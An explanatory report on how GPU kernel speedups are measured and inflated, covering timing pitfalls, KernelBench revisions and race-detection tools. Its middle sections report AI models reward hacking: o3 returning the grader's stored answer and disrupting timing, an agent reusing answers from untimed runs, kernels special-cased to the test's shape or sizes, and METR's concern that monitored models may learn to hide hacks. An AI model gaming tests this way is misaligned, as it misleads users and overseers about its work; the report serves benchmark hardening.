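A speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new kernel's. Anything that makes the baseline's time too long or the new kernel's time too short inflates the speedup beyond what users of the kernel will get.

### Waiting for the GPU

A kernel launch returns almost at once because the CPU only puts the kernel in a queue, then carries on while the GPU works. A program that reads the clock just before and just after the launch therefore measures only the launch, as PyTorch's documentation shows with Python's ordinary timer. In NVIDIA's *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications*, the average launch took 2.61 microseconds. If only that launch were timed, a kernel that needs 1 millisecond of GPU time would seem about 380 times as fast as a properly timed baseline that takes just as long.

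The common solution, according to the speech-recognition company Speechmatics, is to make the CPU wait for all queued GPU work before it reads the clock. Most harnesses also use CUDA events, which are markers placed in the queue on either side of the kernel. The GPU notes the time as it reaches each one:

```
before.record()
kernel(x)
after.record()
torch.cuda.synchronize()
ms = before.elapsed_time(after)
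```

A program can have several such queues, called streams, whose work runs in parallel. An event covers only its own stream, so if a kernel sends its real work to a second stream, the GPU can pass both markers while that work is still running. The measured time is then close to zero, yet the output may be correct by the time anyone checks it. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a 2025 revision of the benchmark, lists this as a common way generated kernels get false scores.

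Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler case in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel tasks. One submission recorded a CUDA graph, which is a series of launches that a program can replay, but its kernel went to a different stream and was left out of the recording. The kernel ran once during the recording and filled the output with correct numbers, but the timed replays did nothing. The harness now waits for the whole GPU to finish and bans extra streams, which also rules out some legitimate uses of them.

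Timing loops also run the same calculation many times. Some submissions exploited this by computing the answer once and returning the stored answer during the timed runs. To prevent this, the harness copies the inputs to new memory addresses before each run.

### Warm-up, caches and clock speed

The first run of a kernel is often slow for reasons unrelated to the kernel. Menlo's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately* repeats a PyTorch example in which one matrix operation took 2,775.5 microseconds on its first call and 22.4 on its second. The first call was slower because it had to load cuBLAS, so comparing the two times gives a speedup of 124 for identical code. Harnesses therefore run each kernel a few times before they start timing. Ouyang and colleagues used 3 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs, and the standard deviation of the timed runs was consistently below 3% of the mean.

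Warm-up can itself make a kernel look too fast, because each run can leave data in the L2 cache, fast memory that the whole GPU shares. In *ThunderKittens 2.0*, Sul and Ré (2026) measured about 21 terabytes per second from this cache on a B200, whose main memory delivers 8. A kernel limited by memory traffic could therefore look up to 2.6 times as fast as an equally fast baseline that has to read from main memory. Menlo noticed the problem when one of its kernels exceeded the highest speed it had observed on the GPU.

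Lin and colleagues clear the cache before every timed run by writing zeros to a 256-megabyte buffer. Sul and Ré found that this slows the measured kernel, so they instead rotate through several sets of inputs totaling about three times the cache's size. Zeng and colleagues found with their convolution kernel that starting with an empty cache isn't always realistic.

GPUs also change their clock speed as they run. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of kernels in three languages, recorded a rise from 1,575 to 2,842 megahertz within one session. Timing all the baseline runs first and all the new kernel's runs afterwards could have produced a 1.8x speedup from the clock alone. The paper's harness alternates between the versions and changes which one goes first. It also does not start if another process is using much of the GPU's memory, since a second program could slow one version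 more than the other.

Another remedy is to lock the GPU's clock speed, which Lin and colleagues fix at 1,500 megahertz. Menlo objects that users don't run their GPUs that way. One of its matrix multiplications took 677 microseconds at the locked base speed and 575 with the clock unlocked. Locking the clock is better for comparing two kernels but worse for predicting how long a user will wait.

Even the values in the input can affect the time. Sul and Ré found that matrix kernels from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library always beat theirs by 100 to 150 trillion operations per second when timed with CUTLASS's own tool. The tool rounds its inputs to whole numbers, which make fewer transistors switch, so the GPU draws less power and is less likely to lower its clock speed. Sul and Ré estimate that benchmark design choices of this sort can change a result by up to 10%. More repetitions won't remove such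 an error, because it's the same in every run.

Inputs can also change how much work a kernel does. For one KernelBench task, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that computes the running product along each row of 32,768 numbers. It first fills the output with zeros, then stops working on a row once the product reaches zero. This gives the right answer for finite numbers. But the test's inputs lie between 0 and 1, and their product rounds to zero within about 150 steps, according to *KernelBench-Verified*, so the kernel skips most of each row. The measured 4.3x speedup would not hold for rows whose product never reaches zero.

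### Small problems

The Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of KernelBench's original tasks took only microseconds on an H100, so launching a kernel could take longer than running it. Suppose a launch takes 10 microseconds and two kernels need 4 and 2 microseconds of work. The measured times are 14 and 12 microseconds, so a twofold speedup appears as only 1.17x.

Launch overhead can also exaggerate a speedup. A PyTorch program with four tiny operations needs four kernel launches, while a fused kernel needs one and may look nearly four times as fast, even if it is badly written. The gain is real for tensors that small, but it is a poor guide to performance on large ones. The lab therefore resized the tasks in the first two levels to take between 1 and 15 ms, which raised ReLU's time from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms.

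CUDA events can also give wrong times for short kernels. If the kernel finishes before the CPU has queued the second marker, the GPU sits idle and the timer counts the idle time. Menlo measured one kernel at 71 microseconds with NVIDIA's profiler and 104 with its Python script. If that happened only to the baseline, it would create an apparent speedup of 1.46. Menlo fixed this by first queuing an untimed matrix multiplication, which keeps the GPU busy until both markers are in place. *Xe-Forge* (2026), a system that optimises kernels for Intel GPUs, does the same.

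### Averaging over tasks

Suppose one kernel is four times as fast as PyTorch and another takes four times as long, so their speedups are 4 and 0.25. The ordinary average is 2.125, which suggests a large gain. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n speedups, is 1, meaning no gain on average. Most careful comparisons use the geometric mean.

A few absurd values can still distort a geometric mean. *KernelBench-Verified* reports that GPT-5.5 recognised the three KernelBench tasks whose answer is always zero and returned zeros immediately, for speedups of 71, 34 and 235. The model's geometric mean on the other Level 2 tasks was 0.85, and including those three would have raised it to about 0.98. In an ordinary average over 100 tasks, those three alone would have contributed 3.4.

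Both averages give every task the same weight, though a real service may spend most of its time in a few kernels. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) weights its tasks by importance instead.

### The hardware limit

No kernel can finish before the GPU has had time to do the arithmetic and move the data. If the two overlap perfectly, the shortest possible time is

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

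KernelBench's ReLU task uses an fp32 matrix of 4,096 by 393,216. That is about 1.61 billion numbers of 4 bytes each, or 6.44 gigabytes. The kernel must read all of this data and write the same amount, about 12.9 gigabytes in total. An H200 moves at most 4.8 terabytes per second, so the job takes at least 2.7 ms, and a much shorter time means the kernel didn't do the work.

The GPT-5.5 ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged scored a speedup of 374. A genuine speedup of that size would have required PyTorch to take at least a second. Scaling Intelligence Lab measured about 7 ms for its resized ReLU task on an H100, which has slower memory than the H200. A minute of arithmetic would have exposed the kernel without anyone reading its code. Testing other input shapes would have missed the problem, because the code returned the input unchanged only when the shape was exactly 4,096 by 393,216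 and ran a proper ReLU on everything else.

Arithmetic usually limits the speed of large matrix multiplications. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in bf16 on an H100. The product requires about 137 billion operations, which take 0.14 ms at 990 trillion per second. Moving the data takes only 0.03 ms.

A time below the limit calls for investigation, but it may be innocent: the data may have been in the cache, or the kernel may legitimately do less work, as in the KernelBench task with a diagonal matrix. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool calculates limits from the shapes of the tensors, so it can't account for savings that depend on the values in them.

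The check also depends on correct hardware specifications. *KernelBench-Verified* lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion bf16 operations per second, four times the lab's figure for the H100, although the two chips have the same arithmetic units. With the larger figure, a false time could be a quarter of the true minimum and still look possible. The check catches only extreme claims, so a ReLU kernel that skipped half the matrix and took 3 ms would pass.

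The limit is useful for honest kernels too, because it shows how much room for improvement is left. Across Lin and colleagues' workloads, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with closeness to the limit (r = 0.10). A kernel could be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times the minimum. They therefore score a kernel with running time $T_k$ against an already optimised baseline with time $T_b$:

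$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\min}}{(T_k - T_{\min}) + (T_b - T_{\min})}$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67.

### A stricter baseline and hidden tests

The original KernelBench ran PyTorch with full fp32 multiplication instead of the faster TF32. A generated kernel could switch on TF32 itself, call NVIDIA's library and collect a large speedup for something that any PyTorch user can have for free. (*KernelBench-Verified* gives TF32 a 19-bit mantissa, but 19 bits is the size of the whole format, including the sign and the exponent.)

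In July 2026, researchers at Meta and Stanford published *KernelBench-Verified*, which turns TF32 on in the baseline and counts a kernel only if it passes on all four input distributions, the original and the three rescaled ones. They tested seven models on an H200, leaving out the three tasks whose answer is always zero. Each model wrote five kernels per task and could not revise them, and the researchers scored the fastest correct one.

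| Model | Speed relative to PyTorch | Tasks solved (%) | Tasks faster than PyTorch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7 | 51.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The speeds are geometric means over the tasks each model solved. Under the original rules, GPT-5.5 would have scored 1.43 instead of 0.88.

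Most of that drop comes from the baseline. The paper reports the two effects separately for each level. On Level 2, which is full of matrix multiplications and convolutions, the TF32 baseline lowered GPT-5.5's score from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. On the single operations of Level 1, the hidden tests lowered the score from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Speedups multiply, so a logarithmic scale divides the drop fairly. On that scale, the baseline accounts for about 60% of the drop on Level 1, 95% on Level 2 and roughly 80% over both levels.

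The hidden tests still matter because they remove incorrect kernels. On 29 of the 250 tasks, at least one model's kernel passed the original test but failed a hidden one. All but three of those tasks were in Level 1, where a shortcut like the ReLU kernel's is easiest. The new baseline only changes the scores of correct kernels, and it made no large difference to any model.

The new baseline also skews the comparison. A kernel that multiplies in full fp32 looks slow because it computes more precisely than the PyTorch code it is compared with. On the other hand, the baseline makes speedups easier to achieve because it runs PyTorch one operation at a time, without the compiler that fuses operations automatically. The team expects that using the compiler would widen the gap on Levels 2 and 3.

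The team repeated the test in bf16, where PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on Level 2 and 1.12 times on Level 3. It also solved fewer tasks, 84.5% on Level 2, down from 99%, so the two tests' averages cover different sets of kernels.

The paper attributes the larger speedup in bf16 to faster multiplication, which makes the time saved by fusing the remaining steps a larger share of the total, but its main example doesn't support this. In that task, a kernel ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed with TF32 and 1.70 times in bf16. The paper estimates that the steps after the multiplication take about 0.15 ms, out of a total of 0.95 ms with TF32 and 0.55 ms in bf16. Removing those steps would give speedups of 1.19 and 1.38. Something else must have made the TF32 kernel nearly five times slower than PyTorch, and fusion alone can't explain the bf16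 result. The model also wrote new kernels for the bf16 test, so the two kernels may differ in more than number format.

### Memory as part of the price

A kernel can gain speed by using more memory, which a speedup figure doesn't show. GPT-5.5's kernels had lower peak memory use than PyTorch on 82% of Level 1 tasks but only 36% of Level 3 tasks, which are whole networks. On Level 3, they used about 14% more memory than PyTorch on average.

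The best cases improved both speed and memory use. One GPT-5.5 kernel for GELU did in one pass what PyTorch did in seven, and ran 8.5 times as fast with 48% of the memory. The speedup is believable because a single pass reduces memory traffic. In another task, Gemini 3 Flash's code was worse than PyTorch on both measures. It stored rearranged copies of a network's weights to save the library a step that takes almost no time. Peak memory rose by 81%, and the code ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed.

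### Single attempts and agents

The seven models received no compiler errors or running times, so the study doesn't measure how well agents do when they revise their code. Diario TI makes this point about CUDA Agent, a trained system that does revise its code. Its developers report that it beats PyTorch's compiler on at least 92% of the tasks in every level. *KernelBench-Verified* gives a reason to ask which precision the compiled baseline used and which inputs the tests covered, though it doesn't refute that result.

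Agents also make measurement noise a bigger problem, because they time many candidates and keep the fastest. If 100 equally fast kernels have measured times that vary by 3%, the one with the best time will typically look 7 or 8% faster than it is. Timing that kernel again, as Databricks' Proteus does, removes most of this error.

### What a speedup claim should state

"GPT-5.5's kernels are 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the figure. A usable version would be "On one H200, the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts ran at 0.88 times the speed of uncompiled PyTorch with TF32 on, as a geometric mean over the solved KernelBench tasks, with fixed shapes and a tolerance of 1 in 1,000." This version gives the hardware, the baseline and its precision, the number of attempts, the type of average, the inputs and the definition of a correct answer.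 Diario TI's list also includes peak memory and exactly what was timed.

A speedup claim for a single kernel should give the running time as well as the ratio, so that others can compare the time with the hardware limit. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), which gives coding agents a list of questions to answer while they optimise, asks for the clock speed, the number of warm-up and timed runs, and the variation between runs. It also asks whether the gain is larger than the noise on that GPU at that moment, and whether any of the kernel's work happens outside the timed part.

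A kernel's speedup can vary widely between GPUs. Wang and colleagues ran correct kernels on several GPUs and compared each kernel's best speedup with its worst. The median ratio of best to worst was 2.15, and the largest was 21.4. On an A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on an L20.

Someone who runs a whole model also needs to know what share of the running time the kernel takes. If a kernel takes 10% of the running time and becomes twice as fast, the model runs only about 5% faster.

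## What happened when AI-written kernels reported speedups that were not real?

The test harness discards a kernel that fails, but one that passes without doing the work can end up in a paper, on a leaderboard or in a product. Researchers call scoring well on a test without doing the intended job reward hacking. The ReLU kernel, for example, scored a speedup of 374 in a benchmark run by returning its input. Other cases became public because the people involved, or outsiders who reran the code, reported them.

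### A memory flaw in Sakana's harness

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system that combined several language models with an evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported that it matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.34 times over all 250 and speedups of at least 50 times on a few operations. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted a claim of kernels up to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. The company also published more than 17,000 kernels that it called verified.

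The search had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to a company statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Outsiders discovered the problem by rerunning the published kernels. One kernel listed at 150 times PyTorch's speed was actually about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana credited a reader who posts as main_horse, according to the copy of its statement in *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of notes on the project.

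Sakana admitted the fault and apologised two days after the announcement. Its chief executive, David Ha, said that preliminary results put the true gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report. The original median speedup of 1.34 was already in that range, because the few absurd values behind the headline claim barely affected the median.

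In September 2025 much of the same team published a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, which runs each kernel on several input shapes and starting values. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 2.5 times on it. The team also ran its revised system on the first two levels of KernelBench, where its kernels averaged 3.13 times PyTorch's speed. When the team left out the tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49 times.

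That fall doesn't measure how many kernels were wrong. The team left out 19 of the 100 tasks in Level 1 and 69 of the 100 in Level 2. For most of the excluded tasks, one reason was that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had classified the PyTorch code as inefficient, and a correct kernel can be faster than inefficient code. Other tasks had outputs that were nearly zero or hardly depended on the input, so a wrong kernel could pass.

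The first set of kernels is still used for comparison, with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's on 59 tasks. For each task, it reviews the kernels that Sakana's archive lists as correct, starting with the fastest, and uses the first one that neither games the test nor only calls PyTorch.

### An answer copied from the grader

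In the next case, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast Triton kernel for running totals. Its submission appeared to finish almost instantly and gave the right answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post from an organisation that tests AI models, explains that the code found and returned the answer the grader had already calculated. The code also interfered with the timing, so the grader didn't measure the real running time.

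METR's staff found the hack by reading the runs with unusually high scores. They then read every run of the tasks where they had found a hack. On the kernel task, 6 of 24 runs contained one. Reading every run revealed far more cases than checking for high scores had, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced a suspicious score.

METR removes successful hacks from the scores it reports. It also tested whether instructions would stop o3 from hacking, using another optimisation task. Without them, the model planned a hack in 80% of 20 runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the figure at 80%. When asked to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, the model planned a hack in 95% of runs, though with 20 runs the difference could easily be chance.

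Lange and colleagues point out in the robust-kbench paper that METR had already judged about 40 KernelBench tasks problematic. METR's post is dated six days before Sakana's announcement.

### A kernel that asked for 256 bytes too many

In January 2026 Wafer, a start-up whose AI agent writes kernels, published an account of a claimed speedup of 104.89 times. The kernel ran on AMD's MI300X and fused a matrix multiplication, a step that randomly zeroes some results, and a softmax. It needed 65,792 bytes of shared memory per block, but the chip allows only 65,536. The version of AMD's software that Wafer was using launched the kernel anyway, without an error. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) says the kernel then read and wrote uninitialised memory and returned garbage.

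The garbage output passed for the same reason that an all-zero softmax passes KernelBench's own test. With 16,384 outputs per row, a typical value is about 0.00006, far below the 0.001 error that the test allowed. The output passed again when Wafer repeated the tests by hand.

Wafer's team became suspicious because the reported time, 0.020 ms, was too short. Multiplying 128 rows by a 16,384-by-16,384 matrix takes about 69 billion operations, so the chip would have had to do about 3,400 trillion per second, roughly 20 times its fp32 peak. (Wafer says 1,000 times, which must be a mistake.) Just reading the matrix from memory would take about 0.2 ms, ten times the reported time.

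Wafer's explanation is probably incomplete. The arrays that exceeded the limit are used only in the softmax, after the multiplication, so garbage in them couldn't have made the multiplication faster. More likely, the kernel never ran properly and the test read whatever was already in the output memory.

A newer version of AMD's software blocks the kernel from launching. Wafer added a check that runs each kernel several times on the same input and rejects it if the outputs are not identical bit for bit. This catches leftover data that differs from run to run. A kernel that wrote zeros every time would still pass both the new check and the old tolerance.

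### Right answers from before the clock started

GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, runs public contests with automatic scoring. In one contest, entrants had to compute the eigendecomposition of batches of symmetric matrices, meaning the directions that each matrix only stretches or flips and the factor for each direction. In mid-2026 an entry led the leaderboard for NVIDIA's B200 with a time of 1,203 microseconds, while the second-place entry took 7,100.

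Twinkle, the AI agent that produced this entry, explains in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* that the harness ran each submission once untimed to check its answers, then timed it on matrices with the same contents. The entry saved its answers from the untimed run and returned them when the same matrices came back, so it computed no eigendecomposition while being timed.

Stricter checking would not have helped, because the entry's answers were correct. GPU MODE's checker multiplied the eigendecomposition back together in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the result with the original matrix, so it didn't need a reference version. The harness also cleared the GPU's cache before each timed run, but this did not affect results the program had stored elsewhere.

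The agent's owner, Matt Suiche, noticed the gap to second place and asked how it had happened. By 13 July 2026 the entry was no longer in the ranking. The fastest version that passed all the checks without stored answers had taken 29.9 ms, about 25 times as long as that entry. Twinkle proposes timing every run on a matrix that the submission has not processed before.

Storing answers can legitimately save time if a service often receives the same matrix twice, but this entry wasn't safe for that either. It identified a batch by its shape and 256 of its numbers, out of about 168 million in the largest batches. Two batches of the same shape that matched in those 256 places but differed elsewhere would have received the same answer.

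### How often it happens

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop study, gives a better sense than single cases of how common false speedups are. It analysed thousands of agent runs with three models. The agents could see one set of tests while they worked, and the researchers kept a second, more realistic set hidden. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations, the score rose on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones.

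Much of that 73.8% may be ordinary overfitting. This definition counts a kernel as a hack even if the agent tuned it honestly for one matrix size and it runs no faster on another. The definition still captures what a buyer would care about. In a breakdown by search length, the share of hacks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Prompting the agent to criticise its own work lowered the KernelBench figure by 17 to 19 percentage points in some settings.

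In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) examined why each failure happened. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 optimised kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple chip. In each round a model revised the best kernel so far, and the harness kept the revision if it scored better on a few known settings. After the search, Gallego ran the winning kernel once on a setting the search had never measured.

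The winning kernels beat the starting kernel by at least 5% in 53 cases, but in 16 of those (30%) the gain disappeared on the new setting. Gallego attributes nine of the 16 to kernels tuned for the measured settings, two to code that gave wrong answers elsewhere, and three to strategies that suited only the measured data. In the other two, the kernel was not at fault, because the new setting was already running at the memory bandwidth limit and could not go faster.

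The 30% also leaves out some cases. For three tasks, the instructions given to the models accidentally named the setting reserved for the final test. Four winners contained code written specially for that setting, and all four passed. When Gallego removed the hint and repeated the search, the special code no longer appeared.

A mathematical argument in the same paper explains why a long search on few tests is risky. Suppose each round reveals one bit, namely whether the new kernel beat the old one. After k such bits from N test cases, the measured score can still be trusted to within roughly

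$$B\sqrt{\frac{k+\ln(1/\beta)}{N}}$$

where B is the range of possible scores and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 10 rounds, β at 0.05 and 1,000 test cases, the margin is about 11% of the range. With three test cases it is about twice the range, so there is no guarantee at all. Gallego's models also saw the speed at each setting, which reveals more than one bit per round.

Better models may help. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 larger programming tasks, none of them about kernels. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although no model closed it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites its own agent. Later versions hacked less often on 38 kernel test cases, even though kernel tasks weren't used to choose which versions to keep. The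 researchers can't say which rewrites caused the improvement.

### Accident, search and intent

Nothing in the code from Wafer's case is aimed at the test, although Wafer calls it reward hacking. The agent appears to have made an ordinary mistake in adding up the memory, and the test's loose tolerance let the faulty kernel pass with a record speed.

Sakana's result required no intent either, because its search could have kept a kernel that benefited from the memory flaw even if no model had identified it.

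Gallego argues that selection alone is enough to produce kernels fitted to the benchmark. The search did not encourage cheating, but the models' explanations suggest that selection was not the only cause. Opus 4.7 described one addition as a fast path for "the benchmark case", and GPT-5.5 justified another by noting that it already knew the benchmark's sizes. The instructions had asked for code that worked for any setting. Engineers often write special cases for common sizes, though, and some of the models' were harmless. For one hash function, Opus 4.7 wrote a separate path for each permitted size and tuned them all equally, and the speedup carried over beyond the benchmark.

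The evidence of intent is strongest for o3, which wrote in a code comment that it would return the grader's answer if it could find it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. This shows that o3 could recognise the plan as unwanted, but not that it considered this while writing the code. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its hacks were what the user wanted. People attempting METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

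Twinkle's account describes a deliberate choice made after reading the harness closely. But the agent wrote this account afterwards, and an agent's explanation of its own motives is weak evidence. The submitted file had the word "reuse" in its name, so there was little attempt at concealment.

### What reading the code revealed

A comment in o3's submission described the problem in plain English, so anyone who opened the submission would have seen it within a minute. The stored eigendecompositions would have taken little longer to spot. Most of Gallego's fitted kernels also contain a telltale `if` that compares a setting with a number from the benchmark. The source code in these cases was readable, but the harness accepted it because it checks only outputs and times.

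Reading the source is less reliable when the code appears to do the full calculation. Lange and colleagues print a kernel from the robust-kbench project that ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source contains a complete three-dimensional convolution in nested loops, followed by an average and the addition of a bias, but the kernel ignores the result and writes the same constant everywhere. The output is still correct, because the task applies softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. Compilers can delete calculations whose results are never used, which would explain the speed. The line that writes the output reveals the trick at once, but a reader who starts at the top has to get through all the loops to reach it.

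Comments can also mislead. Another kernel in the same paper multiplies by a diagonal matrix 51 times as fast as PyTorch, mostly by skipping the multiplications by zero. One of its comments reads "Write only if in bounds", but the code below it always writes, and puts a zero wherever the position is out of bounds. The kernel handles columns in groups of 128, so if a matrix has 100 columns, the 28 extra threads in each row write zeros over the start of the next row. Whether the zeros survive depends on which thread writes last. The kernel passed KernelBench, which tests only one size. The speedup is real for that size, and only a careful reading or a test at another size would reveal the fault.

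Some faults leave almost no trace in the source code. In one of Gallego's cryptographic tasks, Opus 4.7 rewrote a small multiplication routine and made the kernel 2.1 times as fast in the measured setting, which used three copies of the routine per thread. The final test used 15 copies, which needed more registers than the chip had, and the kernel ran at about a third of its original speed. The code contains no suspicious branch, and the model never mentioned the failing setting in ten rounds of explanations. Gallego found the problem by running the kernel with 15 copies.

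Wafer's kernel is an intermediate case. The source gives the sizes of its arrays, and a reader who added them up and knew the chip's limit would have seen that they exceeded it, but the team looked for the fault only after seeing an impossible running time.

A measurement or a score also revealed Sakana's fault, o3's hack and the eigendecomposition entry. It then took reading to find out what had gone wrong, which people need to know to fix the harness. Wafer's first manual retest, for instance, passed, and only understanding the fault led to the new check.

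METR warns that if developers train models by penalising every hack a monitor notices, the models may learn to hack in ways the monitor misses and stop writing comments that explain what they are doing. Reading their code could then become less useful. METR prefers to fix the flaw in the scoring code without penalising the model, so that any remaining hacks stay easy to see.

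## How are data races and memory errors found in GPU kernels?

Martínez and Sorensen found in their audit of KernelBench that a softmax kernel with a missing barrier still passed the test. A data race like this can leave every tested output correct, so race detectors check which threads access which memory locations, and in what order.

This fragment adds four numbers in shared memory. Four threads run it, and `t` is the thread's number:

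```
s[t] = x[t];
__syncthreads();
if (t < 2) s[t] += s[t + 2];
__syncthreads();
if (t == 0) s[0] += s[1];
```

Suppose `x` holds 3, 1, 4 and 2. Thread 0 adds 3 and 4 to get 7, thread 1 adds 1 and 2 to get 3, and after the second barrier thread 0 adds the two results to get 10. Without the second barrier, thread 0 may read `s[1]` before thread 1 has updated it, in which case it adds the old value, 1, and gets 8.

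On an older chip, the total would probably be 10 every time. All four threads belong to one warp, and NVIDIA's GPUs before the Volta generation ran a warp's threads in lockstep, so thread 1 would finish its addition in time. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer*, the manual for a set of checking tools, warns that programmers can't rely on lockstep execution on newer chips.

Races between warps can stay hidden too. On a CPU, the operating system interrupts threads at unpredictable moments, so their order varies from run to run. Donaldson (2014), in *The GPUVerify Method*, points out that GPU threads don't get such interruptions. One GPU model may therefore perform the racing accesses in the same harmless order every time, and the program may fail only when a customer runs it on another model.

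### Recording accesses during a run

Compute Sanitizer, which comes with CUDA, contains four tools that add their checks to the compiled kernel, so they don't need special compiler options or readable source code. A team could use them on PTX that a language model wrote directly.

The racecheck tool records accesses to shared memory and reports any data races it finds there. For the sum without its second barrier, it should report thread 1's write and thread 0's read, with both line numbers if the compiler kept them. It can report the race even when the total is correct. It also flagged the softmax kernel in Martínez and Sorensen's audit.

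Racecheck covers only shared memory, so it can't find a race in which two blocks write to the same cell of global memory. Global memory is harder to monitor because it is much larger. A large GPU has tens of gigabytes of it, while each block has at most a few hundred kilobytes of shared memory. Researchers have built detectors that cover global memory, and Vu and Tan list Barracuda, CURD and ScoRD among the existing race detectors.

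Any tool of this kind can check only the run it observes, and using the tool takes time. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* say that programs run "much slower" under Compute Sanitizer, without giving a factor, and that some kernels may exceed the system's time limit as a result. In Vu and Tan's tests, Compute Sanitizer also missed all four data races among their 82 bugs.

False alarms are also a problem. Martínez and Sorensen saw racecheck report races in fast NVIDIA matrix multiplication kernels, but suspect the reports were wrong. This is plausible because NVIDIA fixed false alarms in racecheck in five releases between 2025.1 and 2026.3. One fix concerned synchronisation between groups of warps on Hopper chips, and fast matrix kernels on those chips use such groups. But nobody has shown that the reported races were harmless, and experts do make synchronisation mistakes in optimised code.

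Developers can list known false alarms in a suppression file, which stops the tool from reporting them. If they list a real race by mistake, the tool won't report it to anyone who runs the tests afterwards.

### Bad addresses, leftover values and partial barriers

The memcheck tool reports reads and writes outside allocated memory, along with the thread and the address. But if two arrays are directly next to each other in memory, a write just past the end of the first lands in the second, and memcheck does not report it because the address is valid.

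The option `--padding 32` leaves 32 unused bytes after each allocation and makes any access to them an error. The padding holds only eight fp32 numbers, so an index that is too large by a whole row could still land beyond it. PyTorch normally requests large blocks of GPU memory and divides them among tensors itself, so an overrun from one tensor into another can stay inside a single allocation, where there is no padding.

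Input size matters here, as it does when comparing outputs. The flash-linear-attention kernel that always writes 4,096 results per block goes out of bounds only if the length isn't a multiple of 4,096. Memcheck would report no error at length 8,192, but at 8,193 the last block would write 4,095 results past the end.

Shared memory has had weaker bounds checks. A user's post on NVIDIA's forum, *Shared memory access violation does not trigger compute-sanitizer*, gives a small program whose bad accesses produced no error. Compute Sanitizer 2026.3 added a check for accesses outside a kernel's shared memory, but only for Hopper and newer chips, and only if the developer compiles the kernel with memcheck's checks built in.

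The initcheck tool looks for reads of memory that nothing has written. By default it checks global memory, and since version 2025.4 it can also check shared memory. It may miss a kernel that reads old results from a reused buffer, because an earlier kernel wrote those values.

A fourth tool, synccheck, checks for misused barriers. If the second barrier in the sum were inside the `if (t < 2)` branch, threads 2 and 3 would never reach it, and the other two might wait forever. Synccheck reports this as divergence between threads. When a barrier covers only part of a warp, the code lists the threads that should take part, and synccheck can't detect that a listed thread never arrives.

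NVIDIA recommends running memcheck first, since the other three tools don't check for bad addresses. Teams that automate these checks also need to set the `--error-exitcode` option. By default, Compute Sanitizer returns exit code 0 if the program itself finishes normally, even when it has found errors, and most test systems treat 0 as a pass.

### Two threads in place of thousands

GPUVerify, developed mainly at Imperial College London, looks for data races without running the kernel. It turns the kernel into an ordinary sequential program with checks, and a theorem prover tries to show that no check can fail. If the prover succeeds, the kernel has no data races for any input values, and no barrier that only some threads of a block reach. *The Design and Implementation of a Verification Technique for GPU Kernels* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2014) proves this guarantee for a formal model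 of how a GPU runs a kernel.

A block of 1,024 threads contains 523,776 pairs of threads, and even two threads with ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Donaldson explains why GPUVerify doesn't have to try every pair and every interleaving.

Barriers divide the kernel into stretches, and two threads of a block can race only within the same stretch. Until the first race in a stretch, no thread has used anything that another thread wrote there, so each thread behaves the same way in any order of execution. If some order produces a race, a tool that logs every access will therefore find a conflict by running the threads in any single order.

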